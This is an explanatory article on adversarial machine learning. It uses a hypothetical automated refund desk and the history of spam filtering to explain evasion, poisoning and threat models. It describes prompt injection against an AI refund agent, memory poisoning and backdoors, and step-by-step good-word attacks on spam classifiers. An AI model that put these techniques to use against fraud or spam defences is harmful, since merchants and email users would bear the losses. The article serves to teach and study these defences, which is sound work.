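# How AI decision systems are deceived by scams and adversarial inputs

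## Where can an automated decision be attacked?

An automated decision system is software that takes in information about a case and decides what to do about it, often without human supervision. Businesses and governments use these systems to sort mail, check identities, score card payments, rank products and grade written work, and some now let them spend money. Some of the people affected by these decisions tamper with the information that goes in to get the result they want. Spammers misspell words, fraudsters forge documents, and sellers plant text on pages that software will read. The study of this tampering and of defences against it is called adversarial machine learning. Much of the early work in the field was on spam filters, but it now also covers image recognition, fraud detection and language models that operate other programs.

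An *adversary* is someone who shapes inputs or training data to make a system decide in their favour. A *decision point* is a step at which an automated system uses an input to accept, reject, score, choose or act. Many decision points use a *classifier*, a program that assigns an input to a category, such as spam or legitimate. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. They supply examples labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure fits a rule that reproduces those answers.

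Most classifiers produce a number, then convert it into a category by comparing it with a cutoff called a *threshold*. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, reports experiments on SpamBayes, a spam filter that gives each message a score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, as spam if it scores above 0.9, and as "unsure" if it scores in between. A *false negative* is a malicious input that the system lets through, and a *false positive* is a legitimate input that it blocks. Moving the threshold without changing the classifier reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

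Where the threshold should sit depends on what the errors cost. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, state the rule in terms of odds. For a shop that must decide whether to refuse a refund claim as fraudulent, it comes to this: refuse when

P(fraud) / P(honest) > (loss from refusing an honest claim) / (loss from paying a fraudulent one)

Suppose that refusing an honest customer costs the shop $200 in future business and paying a fraudulent refund costs it $50. The first loss is four times the second, so the shop should refuse only when fraud is more than four times as probable as honesty, which means a probability of fraud above 80%. A forger can therefore get a refund even if the software estimates a 75% chance that the claim is fraudulent.

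Unlike a classifier, which only sorts inputs, an *AI agent* takes actions through tools, such as browsing, sending mail or making payments. The agent is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The surrounding software runs whatever tool the model's output calls for, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats the cycle until the task ends.

### A refund desk, step by step

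Suppose an online retailer has automated its refunds. A customer receives damaged goods and emails a claim with a photograph. The retailer does not ask for cheap items back because, as the trade publication Practical Ecommerce explains, handling and inspecting them would cost more than they are worth. The claim passes a mail filter, an identity check, a fraud score and finally an AI agent, which reads the text, looks at the photograph and issues the refund. The retailer then saves the outcome as training data for the next version of its software.

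At the mail filter the adversary controls the wording and the attachments. A false negative here earns no money, only a hearing.

The identity check compares a photograph of a document, and perhaps of a face, with the customer's account. The law firm Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) points out that businesses now accept pictures of passports, cheques, receipts and damaged cars in place of the originals. Image generators can fabricate all of these, and the adversary controls everything in the picture they submit. An adversary who passes the check can make claims under someone else's good record or return after a ban.

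A claim with a low fraud score skips human review. The score is based on the account's age, its earlier claims, the amount claimed and the delivery record. An adversary can control some of these inputs by letting an account age for a year and keeping the amount small, but they cannot easily rewrite the courier's log.

The next point of attack is the agent, where a wrong decision results in a payment. The adversary supplies both the text and the photograph, and can use them to present false evidence that might also have deceived a human clerk or to attempt *prompt injection*, which is placing text in material a language model reads with the intention that the model follow it as an instruction.

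An attacker can also exploit the way outcomes are recorded. If the retailer records every paid claim as honest unless someone objects, each successful fraud becomes a training example of an honest claim. In their experiments on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues let the attacker add training messages only under the label "spam", and remarked that messages labelled legitimate could support stronger attacks. A refund system that treats payment as proof of honesty gives the attacker that stronger position, because it lets them add fraudulent claims labelled honest.

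The desk is a composite, but real merchants have received fake photographs of damaged goods. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) reports that Scott Tannen, chief executive of the bedding company Boll & Branch, received pictures of torn sheets in which the rip did not look like fraying cotton and one image still had an AI watermark. It adds that a search of recent tickets found a handful more. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has entries on the same fraud in two markets. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used for E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2025) covers buyers who exploited a "refund without return" policy, and OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* (2026) covers claims on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac.

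It is hard to tell how common the fraud is. *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams*, in Retail Gazette, reports that fake damage claims are the fastest-growing form of return abuse, but that statement comes from Forter, which sells fraud prevention and so has a reason to overstate the problem. Tannen's cases may understate it, since he caught those forgeries because they were crude, and we don't know how many better ones the company paid.

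### What the adversary wants, knows and can touch

We can't say whether the desk is secure until we specify the adversary. A *threat model* states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) links what the adversary wants to the two errors. An adversary who wants to get at an asset usually needs a false negative, while one who wants to obstruct normal business usually needs false positives. In the paper's example of obstruction, an unscrupulous merchant tries to make a security system block traffic to a competitor's shop.

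Dalvi and colleagues model an adversary who incurs a cost for each feature of the input they change, and who alters the input only if the cheapest successful disguise costs less than the deception earns. The disguise must also leave the deception profitable. A spammer's advertisement must still sell something, and a forged refund claim must still ask for enough money to justify the effort. A defence can therefore succeed without being impossible to beat, if beating it costs the forger more than the refund on a set of sheets.

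*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, defines the usual terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and watch the results. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere between. The refund forger is close to black-box, since they send a claim and learn only whether the money arrives. Even so, recent techniques can fool classifiers using only their answers, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. At a refund desk, each query requires a purchase and perhaps the loss of an account, which would stop most individuals but maybe not an organised ring.

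Real attackers often use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a trusted site to steal passwords). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any mathematical optimisation. The sample excludes anything that fooled the detector completely, so the study cannot rule out more sophisticated attacks.

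The threat model also covers the attacker's access. The forger controls the inputs and, through the retailer's filing habits, some of the training data, but not the software's code or the courier's records. For planning purposes, Barreno and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data, following the security principle that it is safer to overestimate an opponent than to underestimate one.

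### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno and colleagues, who worked at the University of California, Berkeley, sort attacks on learning systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** A *causative* attack alters the training data and so changes the classifier. An *exploratory* attack leaves the classifier as it is and exploits the mistakes it already makes. The word suggests scouting, but it covers the whole attack.
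- **Security violation.** An *integrity* attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives. An *availability* attack denies service, usually by causing false positives.
- **Specificity.** A *targeted* attack concerns one particular input or victim. An *indiscriminate* attack concerns a broad class of them.

The axes are independent, which gives eight kinds of attack. The refund desk is open to all of them.

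| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative, integrity** | A forger plans one large claim for a camera. They first file small, genuine camera claims in the same wording, so that the retrained fraud score will pass the large one. | A ring files genuine claims from many accounts in a house style. After retraining, any fraud in that style has a better chance. |
| **Causative, availability** | A marketplace seller of shoddy kettles files crude fake claims that name the kettle. The retrained score then refuses honest buyers of that kettle. | A saboteur fills obvious frauds with the everyday words of honest claims. The retrained score refuses so many customers that the retailer switches it off. |
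| **Exploratory, integrity** | A forger reworks one picture of torn sheets until the agent pays. | A ring sends many different claims and repeats whichever ones succeed. |
| **Exploratory, availability** | Someone files blatant frauds in a rival's name, and the retailer's rules lock the rival's account. | Someone floods the desk with huge images that take long to analyse, and honest claims wait. |

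The causative integrity attack is the least intuitive of these, because the adversary's preparatory messages are harmless. Barreno and colleagues illustrate it with a filter that counts words and ignores their order. The spammer first sends the innocent message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", planning to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" later. Both messages contain the same words, so if the filter trains on the first as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to pass the second. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it works less well if the advertisement contains words that strongly indicate spam.

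The rows also differ in how much the adversary must accomplish. A fraudster must get a false claim past every decision point before payment, while a saboteur who wants honest claims to fail needs to cause an error at only one. Each extra check that makes fraud harder can therefore also give a saboteur another place to attack. Barreno and colleagues nonetheless found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself in the literature they surveyed. They suspected that an attacker who wants to stop a service but cannot influence its training has easier ways to do it.

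### The same attacks in NIST's terms

The NIST taxonomy keeps much of this scheme under other names, classifying attacks by when they happen. *Poisoning* attacks happen during training and correspond to causative attacks. *Evasion* attacks alter an input so that a finished system misjudges it, and correspond to exploratory integrity attacks. A backdoor attack requires control at both stages, because the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the same pattern to the finished system. If an agent keeps notes between cases, an adversary who corrupts those notes changes later decisions without any retraining. This is commonly called poisoning too, even though it happens after training.

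"Integrity" means roughly the same in both schemes. "Availability" is broader in NIST's and covers any disruption of timely and reliable access, including inputs designed to make a model waste time and energy. The flood of huge images in the table fits this definition better than one based on false positives. Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" in two ways. In poisoning, it means an attack on a few chosen cases, much as it does for the Berkeley group. In evasion, it means that the adversary chooses which wrong answer the classifier will give, rather than accepting any wrong answer.

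NIST also has categories with no Berkeley counterpart. Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data. Misuse covers users who get around a developer's restrictions on a generative model. NIST lists prompt injection through a document or web page separately, as *indirect* prompt injection. It depends on resource control, the ability to alter material that the model will later read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions in a single channel. In Berkeley terms, most such attacks on the refund agent would count as exploratory integrity attacks, because they leave the training untouched and send the money to the wrong person.

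### Random error and adversarial error

Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled cases kept out of training. This accuracy estimates how often the classifier will err on new cases, provided that those cases come from the same source as the test set. Barreno and colleagues call this condition the stationarity assumption and regard its failure as the central problem of secure learning.

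Data sources drift for innocent reasons too, such as customers buying different things in December, and engineers have methods for tracking such changes. An adversary's changes differ because, as Dalvi and colleagues observe, they are a function of the classifier itself. Barreno and colleagues formalize this as a game. The defender trains a classifier *f* on a dataset *X*, and the attacker then uses a procedure *A* to produce the distribution of cases on which *f* will be tested. The procedure takes both the dataset and the classifier as inputs, so the distribution is *A*(*X*, *f*). The attacker picks cases because *f* gets them wrong, whereas the cases in an ordinary test are picked without *f* in mind.

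If a fraud score misses 1% of fraudulent claims in testing, a forger who sends one claim has a 1% chance of success. If they send 100 variants, each with an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 variants, it is about 95%. Once a claim works, they can send it again, and the miss rate on that claim is 100% until the retailer changes something. The 1% figure was correct, but it applies to claims that nobody had selected for getting past the score.

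Adding checks helps less than the same kind of reasoning suggests. Suppose each of the desk's four decision points misses one fraud in ten. If the errors are independent, one fraudulent claim in 10,000 gets through, and a forger who starts afresh each time and learns only whether the money came would need about 10,000 attempts on average. But if the retailer keeps the same classifiers and tells the forger which check stopped each claim, with a message such as "we could not verify your identity", the forger can keep whatever has already worked and change only the part that failed. That takes about ten attempts per check, or forty in all.

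*Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps deciding correctly when an adversary chooses the inputs. It has to be measured separately from test accuracy, by someone who tries to make the system fail. Barreno and colleagues warn that changes that protect a learning algorithm against worst-case attacks generally make it less effective on average. A retailer that compares two fraud scores by test accuracy alone may therefore buy the one that is easier to fool.

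## How did spammers and spam filters adapt to each other?

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, most of it advertising or fraud. It is profitable because sending it costs almost nothing. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, put the response rate at 15 per million messages at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue. A trick that gets even slightly more messages past the filters is therefore worth money, and spammers and filter developers have been adapting to each other since the 1990s.

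### Keyword lists and misspellings

The first filters applied rules that people wrote by hand. Early spam was easy to catch this way. Fawcett's *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* describes predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!" and messages addressed to "Undisclosed_recipients". Mail programs could discard these after checking the header, the block of sender and routing information above the text. Later filters also scanned the text for words like "viagra". Graham found that the word "click" alone identified 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with 1.2% false positives.

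Spammers responded by disguising words so that people could still read them but filters could not match them. Fawcett's examples include "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee!". Other spammers used HTML, the code that controls how a mail program displays a message. HTML comments do not appear on the screen, so a spammer could put one in the middle of "free". The recipient saw the whole word, while a simple filter found only "fr" and "ee".

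Some developers then had their filters strip out the stray punctuation and false code before scanning, and count both as evidence of spam. This worked better against some tricks than others. In *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox*, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) tracked two tricks at Hotmail, Microsoft's mail service. In 2003, 5% of spam replaced ordinary letters with their numeric HTML codes. Legitimate mail hardly ever does this, so the trick was easy to detect, and spammers had dropped it by 2004. The other trick was to break up words with comments and other tags. It has many variants, some of them hard to detect, and its share of spam rose from 7% in 2003 to 15% in 2004.

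Users also had to keep revising handwritten rules as spam changed. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) objected to this in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, and also objected that a rule gives only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. Graham spent about six months writing such rules. He found the last few percent of spam very hard to recognise, and each time he made the rules stricter, he lost more legitimate mail.

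### Filters that learn from examples

Sahami and colleagues, at Stanford and Microsoft Research, trained a classifier on messages labelled junk or legitimate. Its inputs were the words of the message, about 35 phrases such as "FREE!", and about 20 other properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in .edu and whether the message arrived at night. To keep false positives rare, the classifier marked a message as junk only if its estimated probability of being junk was above 99.9%.

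On 251 test messages that arrived after the training mail, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk using words alone. Adding the phrases and other properties raised this to 98.3%, with no false positives. The filter did worse on one week of one person's mail, catching 36 of 45 junk messages and blocking three of 177 legitimate ones. However, the three blocked messages were a forwarded spam message and two news stories of little importance to the user.

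Bayesian spam filtering took four years to catch on. Graham told Haskins in an interview that the earlier filters had worked so poorly that filtering did not seem viable. *Better Bayesian Filtering* looks back on two papers from 1998, and the more effective of their filters caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham reported that his own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. He had trained it on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages of his own and measured its results on his own mail, so the figures don't show how well it would work for other people. He thought each user should train a personal filter in this way, using a "delete as spam" button.

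A spammer can hide an obscenity from a fixed word list by misspelling it, but a filter that retrains on new mail learns the new spelling. Graham found the misspelling to be much stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling, because honest correspondents never write the word that way. His filter also picked up signs of spam he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

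Some later filters didn't analyze words. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe a method that builds one compression model from spam and another from good mail, then checks which compresses a new message better. It analyzes characters, so splitting a word has little effect on it. In evaluations it beat the usual learning methods, but the models are large and may contain pieces of real people's email, which makes them awkward for a company to distribute.

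### How a naive Bayes filter adds up the evidence

Both Sahami's filter and Graham's are forms of *naive Bayes*, a method that learns by counting. For each word *w*, the filter compares the share of spam that contains it with the share of legitimate mail that contains it, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

weight(*w*) = log [ P(*w* | spam) / P(*w* | legitimate) ]

The weight is positive for a word more common in spam and negative for a word more common in legitimate mail. To judge a new message, the filter starts from the overall odds of spam and adds the weight of each word:

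log-odds of spam = log [ P(spam) / P(legitimate) ] + sum of the weights

If the total is above the threshold, the filter blocks the message. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words appear independently of one another within each kind of mail. That assumption is false, since "Nigeria" and "beneficiary" tended to appear in the same scam emails, but it lets the filter score each word separately and add up the scores.

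Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the starting value is 0, and the threshold is also 0. A message contains three spam words with weights of +2, +3 and +1. The weights are natural logarithms, so these words are roughly 7, 20 and 3 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The total is 6, so the odds that the message is spam are about 400 to 1.

The spammer now adds words that weigh −0.8 each, which are a little over twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Seven of them lower the total to 6 − 5.6 = 0.4, and the filter still blocks the message. An eighth lowers it to −0.4, and the message goes through with the advertisement intact, including its three spam words. Ordinary words are enough because the filter adds their weights whether or not they relate to the rest of the message.

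Filters that are cautious about false positives are easier to evade. A 99.9% threshold, like the one Sahami and colleagues used, corresponds to log-odds of about 6.9, so the example message, with log-odds of 6, would get through without any added words.

Graham's version counts only the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from neutral. One spam got past it by luck because it contained "perl" and "python", programming languages that came up in Graham's mail, and "Morris", the name of a friend. To do this deliberately, spammers had to work out which words would get a message through.

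### Random words and good words

Many spammers padded their messages with random words, but this mostly failed. When Graham-Cumming tested the tactic against POPFile, a naive Bayes filter, only 0.04% of the padded messages got through (*Does Bayesian Poisoning Exist?*, 2006).

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, worked out why. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. Like naive Bayes, a maximum entropy filter adds up weights, but it sets them jointly to make its decisions on the training mail as accurate as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, which sounds high but partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were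 easier to fool.

In both filters the average dictionary word had a positive weight, so adding random words made a message look more like spam. Most email was spam by then, and much of that spam already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a friend.

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, got a different result with SpamBayes. They added words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. SpamBayes classified 858 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate when they added 400 dictionary words, and 943 when they added only 100 common English words. CRM114, another statistical filter, caught every version. Graham-Cumming notes the criticism that the messages had almost no header information, which most statistical filters rely on heavily.

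Common words work better than random ones because they appear in everybody's mail, but they also appear in spam, and Lowd and Meek calculated that a spammer would need around a thousand of them. The words that work best are common in ordinary writing and rare in spam. A spammer can find them without any contact with the filter by comparing a public collection of text with a collection of spam, but would have to guess which public collection to use. The best list against a naive Bayes filter came from news vocabulary, and 112 words from it got half of the blocked spam through. The same list took 735 words against a maximum entropy filter, compared with 149 for the best list against that filter.

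A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones arrive does far better than one who can't. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with a legitimate message that the filter passes. The spammer removes its words one at a time, then adds words from the spam, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds one dictionary word at a time to the version that was just blocked, removing each word before trying the next. If the filter passes the message with a word added, that word is a good word.

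To rank the good words this finds, the spammer adds each one in turn to the borderline message, along with a known spam word. The good words that still get the message through outweigh the spam word, and repeating the test with other spam words narrows the list to the strongest. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

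| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common words in Usenet discussion groups | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Common in ordinary text, rare in spam (best list for each filter) | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether it is worth sending some 69,000 test messages to save a few words depends on how much spam the sender can then deliver. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, while 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts.

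The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer false negatives, but adding nine words was enough to get spam past it. The filter also gave some words very large weights. The most effective word a spammer could add supplied 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for the most effective word against the naive Bayes filter.

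Lowd and Meek considered several defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the web. They suggested in 2005 that a spammer could also have a language model write sentences around the words. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would only make the spammer send more test messages, and it would also let more spam through. Dalvi and colleagues had proposed predicting the spammer's best disguise and adjusting the filter to it, but Lowd and Meek thought this assumed too much about what each side knows.

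Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, an attack with the strongest words cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for a naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for a maximum entropy filter. They then added 5,000 test messages, in which the spam was disguised, to the training data and gave these messages extra weight. After this retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack. The improvement lasts only until the spammer finds new words, but they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than finding them.

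### Did good words matter in practice?

Graham-Cumming noticed that companies' opinions on this question matched the products they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said that added words defeated Bayesian filters. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that they had little effect. Graham also thought that added words would fail. He argued that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the vocabulary of their work, which differ for every recipient and which spammers cannot know. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a sceptical essay of the time, answered that personal filters would not stop spammers either.

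Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on everyone's mail together, while Graham was defending personal filters, so their results do not refute him. They apply to a large provider that uses one filter for all its customers. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, by Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, offers some evidence on how much different people's filters have in common. In three archives of spam from 2006, about 80% of the 100 most common words in one month were also in the top 100 of another month. Spam vocabulary was stable and users received much the same spam, so their filters probably treated many of the same words as signs of spam. But Graham's argument was about the words that indicate legitimate mail, and an archive of spam cannot show whether people share those.

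After reviewing the published attacks, Graham-Cumming concluded that the threat was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". His own successful attack on POPFile took 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a remote image that let him detect when the message was opened. The attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images. He also tried poisoning a filter with one-word spams, and needed 341,700 of them to get 101 real spams delivered.

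His case depends on denying spammers any feedback, which a large public mail service can't do because anyone can open an account. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter. Some also watched their accounts during a campaign and changed the message when it stopped arriving. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) call the good-word attack one of the techniques spammers use most. They cite a 2005 experiment in which four filters that were up to 98% accurate on normal mail fell to between 50% and 75% accuracy when the spam was mixed with pieces of legitimate messages. Their defence divides each message into parts and blocks the whole message if any part looks like spam, so that good words in one part cannot offset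 bad words in another.

These are experiments, and it is harder to find out what spammers gained in practice. The longest record comes from Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*. They ran 2.2 million spam messages, collected between 1998 and 2010, through six releases of SpamAssassin, a free filter that scores messages against a long list of rules. For five of the six releases, the new rules matched less and less spam after the release date. The share of spam with subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1% once a rule covered them. Other tricks persisted despite detection, and the share with illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began to look for them. About a fifth of the spam in 2010 was still plain spam that most releases caught easily.

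This evidence is indirect, because Guerra and colleagues tested for tricks in how messages were constructed, not for good words, and their archive holds everything sent to its trap addresses, including messages that no filter would have let through. Developers also tend to write a rule when a trick is at its most popular, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Still, the record fits many spammers of widely varying skill better than one clever opponent. Some adapted quickly, while others kept using old software. If that is right, the attacks in the laboratory papers show what the most capable spammers could do to a filter that looked only at words, but are weak evidence about the average message.

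### Pictures of words

Spammers also evaded text filters by putting the advertisement in an image. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe the usual form as an image of the sales pitch with random, innocent text beneath it. The innocent words got the message past learned filters, and their randomness defeated systems that looked for copies of known spam. Software that reads text in images was too slow for mail servers at the time, and probably not accurate enough against someone trying to fool it.

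At first, spammers kept images on websites and linked to them in their emails. This saved bandwidth because most recipients never opened the message. After many providers blocked images from the web, spammers put the images inside the messages. Providers then began to match identical images across millions of emails, so spammers varied each image slightly or cut it into pieces that the mail program reassembled on the screen. In 2007, these messages were still among the hardest for software to identify.

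### Judging the sender

Email providers can block spam by where it comes from, even if the spammer changes every word of the message. Each computer that delivers mail has an IP address, a number that identifies it on the internet, and providers share blacklists of addresses that have sent spam. Most of these lists were updated hourly in 2007, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour, then moved to another. Others rented home computers that criminals had infected with malicious software. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman mention one operator who charged $3 per computer per month. Blacklists can also block mail from honest people who inherit an address that a spammer has used.

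Domain names, such as the part of an email address after the @ sign, make a steadier basis for reputation, but email was designed without any check that a message comes from the domain it names. A spammer could write a well-known shop's address in the "From" line and benefit from the trust that filters and customers gave the shop. Three standards now address this, and all of them use the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains:

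- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. Sender ID, which came out in 2004, was a related scheme.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain has published.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets its owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

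Spammers adapted quickly to email authentication. When Sender ID was new, more spammers than legitimate senders used it, because anyone can register a new domain and publish correct records for it. Passing the check shows which domain sent a message, not whether the sender is honest. Authentication still helps filters learn which domains to trust, because spammers can't easily impersonate a domain with a good reputation. By 2007, almost 40% of legitimate mail complied with Sender ID. A criminal can still pass the check by registering a domain that looks like a bank's or by breaking into a real customer's account.

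### Why email stayed usable

Spammers did not give up, although Graham had hoped that good filters would make spam unprofitable. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spam grew from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007. They add that only a small fraction of it reached people, and that most users found it an annoyance rather than a reason to abandon email. Heckerman worked on Microsoft's filters, so this is partly a company's view of its own product. But Jorgensen and colleagues, who were at a university, also wrote in 2008 that most users did not see spam as a serious threat.

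An email provider with hundreds of millions of users sees the same spam campaign arrive in many mailboxes at once and can block the later copies. Providers also keep trap accounts that should receive no legitimate mail, so anything sent to them is an example of spam. A spammer who finds a message that gets past the learned filter must therefore also vary it between recipients without losing the features that got it through.

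Users supplied the labels that spam filters learned from. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 people had sorted by hand, and left it unchanged for many months. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and its engineers could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour. This speed mattered because filters trained on recent spam did much better than those trained on mail only a few weeks old. But Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were only rotating through the same tricks.

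Combining different kinds of evidence made each trick less effective. Karlberger and colleagues wrote software that replaced suspicious words in spam with more innocent synonyms. They tested it on 100 messages, after removing all header lines except the subject. DSPAM, which depends mainly on words, missed 25 of the originals and 56 of the most heavily altered versions. SpamAssassin's misses rose from 25 to 32, and Gmail's from 15 to 23. The synonyms did fool the word-based part of SpamAssassin, which gave its lowest possible spam score to 25% of the messages, up from 10%. But SpamAssassin also checks links against a list of known spam sites. A single listed link could add more than 10 points when 5 were enough to block a message, so spammers would have had to keep changing websites as well as words.

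### Spam written by language models

The synonym software made clumsy substitutions, such as "locomote" for "go" and "nexus" for "link", and Karlberger and colleagues suggested having a person pick out the versions that sounded natural. A language model can now rewrite the message fluently, as many times as the spammer likes. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks estimated that AI generated 51% of the spam in its data as of April 2025. The estimate was about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money or information.

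These figures depend on a detector, since spammers do not say how they write. According to KBI Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*, which reprints Barracuda's account, the researchers had mail going back to February 2022 and assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT's release that November. They could therefore estimate the detector's false-positive rate from how much of that older mail it marked as machine-written. The test cannot show how much machine-written text the detector misses, and the researchers describe their estimate as conservative. The estimate would be too high if people's writing has changed since 2022 in ways that the detector mistakes for a machine's.

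We can't tell from the share of spam written by AI how much of it reached inboxes. The study found that attackers used language models to polish their emails and to produce several versions of the same one. Polishing removes spelling mistakes that a filter might count as evidence of spam, and multiple versions make copies harder to match. Even so, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, did not find this worrying as long as the generated spam remains text. The earlier contest between spammers and filters gives some support for his view. Better wording doesn't take a link off a blocklist or improve a domain's bad record, so a spammer who writes with a language model still has to replace both.

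## What is the best rule when people change their inputs to pass it?

Spammers can reword a message for almost nothing, but a new web address costs them money. A designer who knows what each change costs can predict which disguises spammers are likely to use and adjust the filter for them. Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Later researchers applied similar models to loans and university admissions. Many of the applicants who adjust their inputs are honest, and the best rule for the institution may be bad for them.

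### Spam filtering as a game

The players are the operator of a filter and a spammer. Each message earns them a payoff that depends on what the message is and what the filter does with it. Dalvi and colleagues used these values in their experiments:

| | Spam | Legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter blocks it** | Operator +1, spammer 0 | Operator −10, spammer 0 |
| **Filter passes it** | Operator −1, spammer +20 | Operator +1, spammer 0 |

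Both players also have costs. The operator may have to pay to measure a feature, which is negligible for email but can be a serious expense in fields such as counter-terrorism. The spammer pays for every feature they change. If *A*(*x*) is the disguised version of a spam message *x*, and *W* is the cost of the disguise, the spammer earns

(20 if the filter passes *A*(*x*), otherwise 0) − *W*(*x*, *A*(*x*))

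Each player tries to maximise their average payoff over all messages.

The operator's payoffs determine the threshold. Blocking a message is the better choice when

P(spam) / P(legitimate) > (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 11/2

This is the rule from the refund desk, with each loss measured as the difference between the right decision and the wrong one. On the log-odds scale that naive Bayes filters use, the threshold is ln(11/2), or about 1.7. In the earlier example, a message scores +6 and a spammer pads it with good words worth −0.8 each. The spammer needed eight words to get below a threshold of 0, but needs only six to get below 1.7. Dalvi and colleagues also tried penalties of 100 and 1,000 for blocking good mail. These raise the threshold to about 3.9 and 6.2, so the spammer would need three words and none, respectively.

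### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

To choose a disguise, the spammer solves an optimisation problem. Let *gap* be the amount by which the message exceeds the threshold. For each possible change *i*, let *w*ᵢ be its cost and *g*ᵢ the amount by which it lowers the score, and let *d*ᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes the change and 0 if not. The spammer must

minimise Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, subject to Σ *g*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ≥ *gap*

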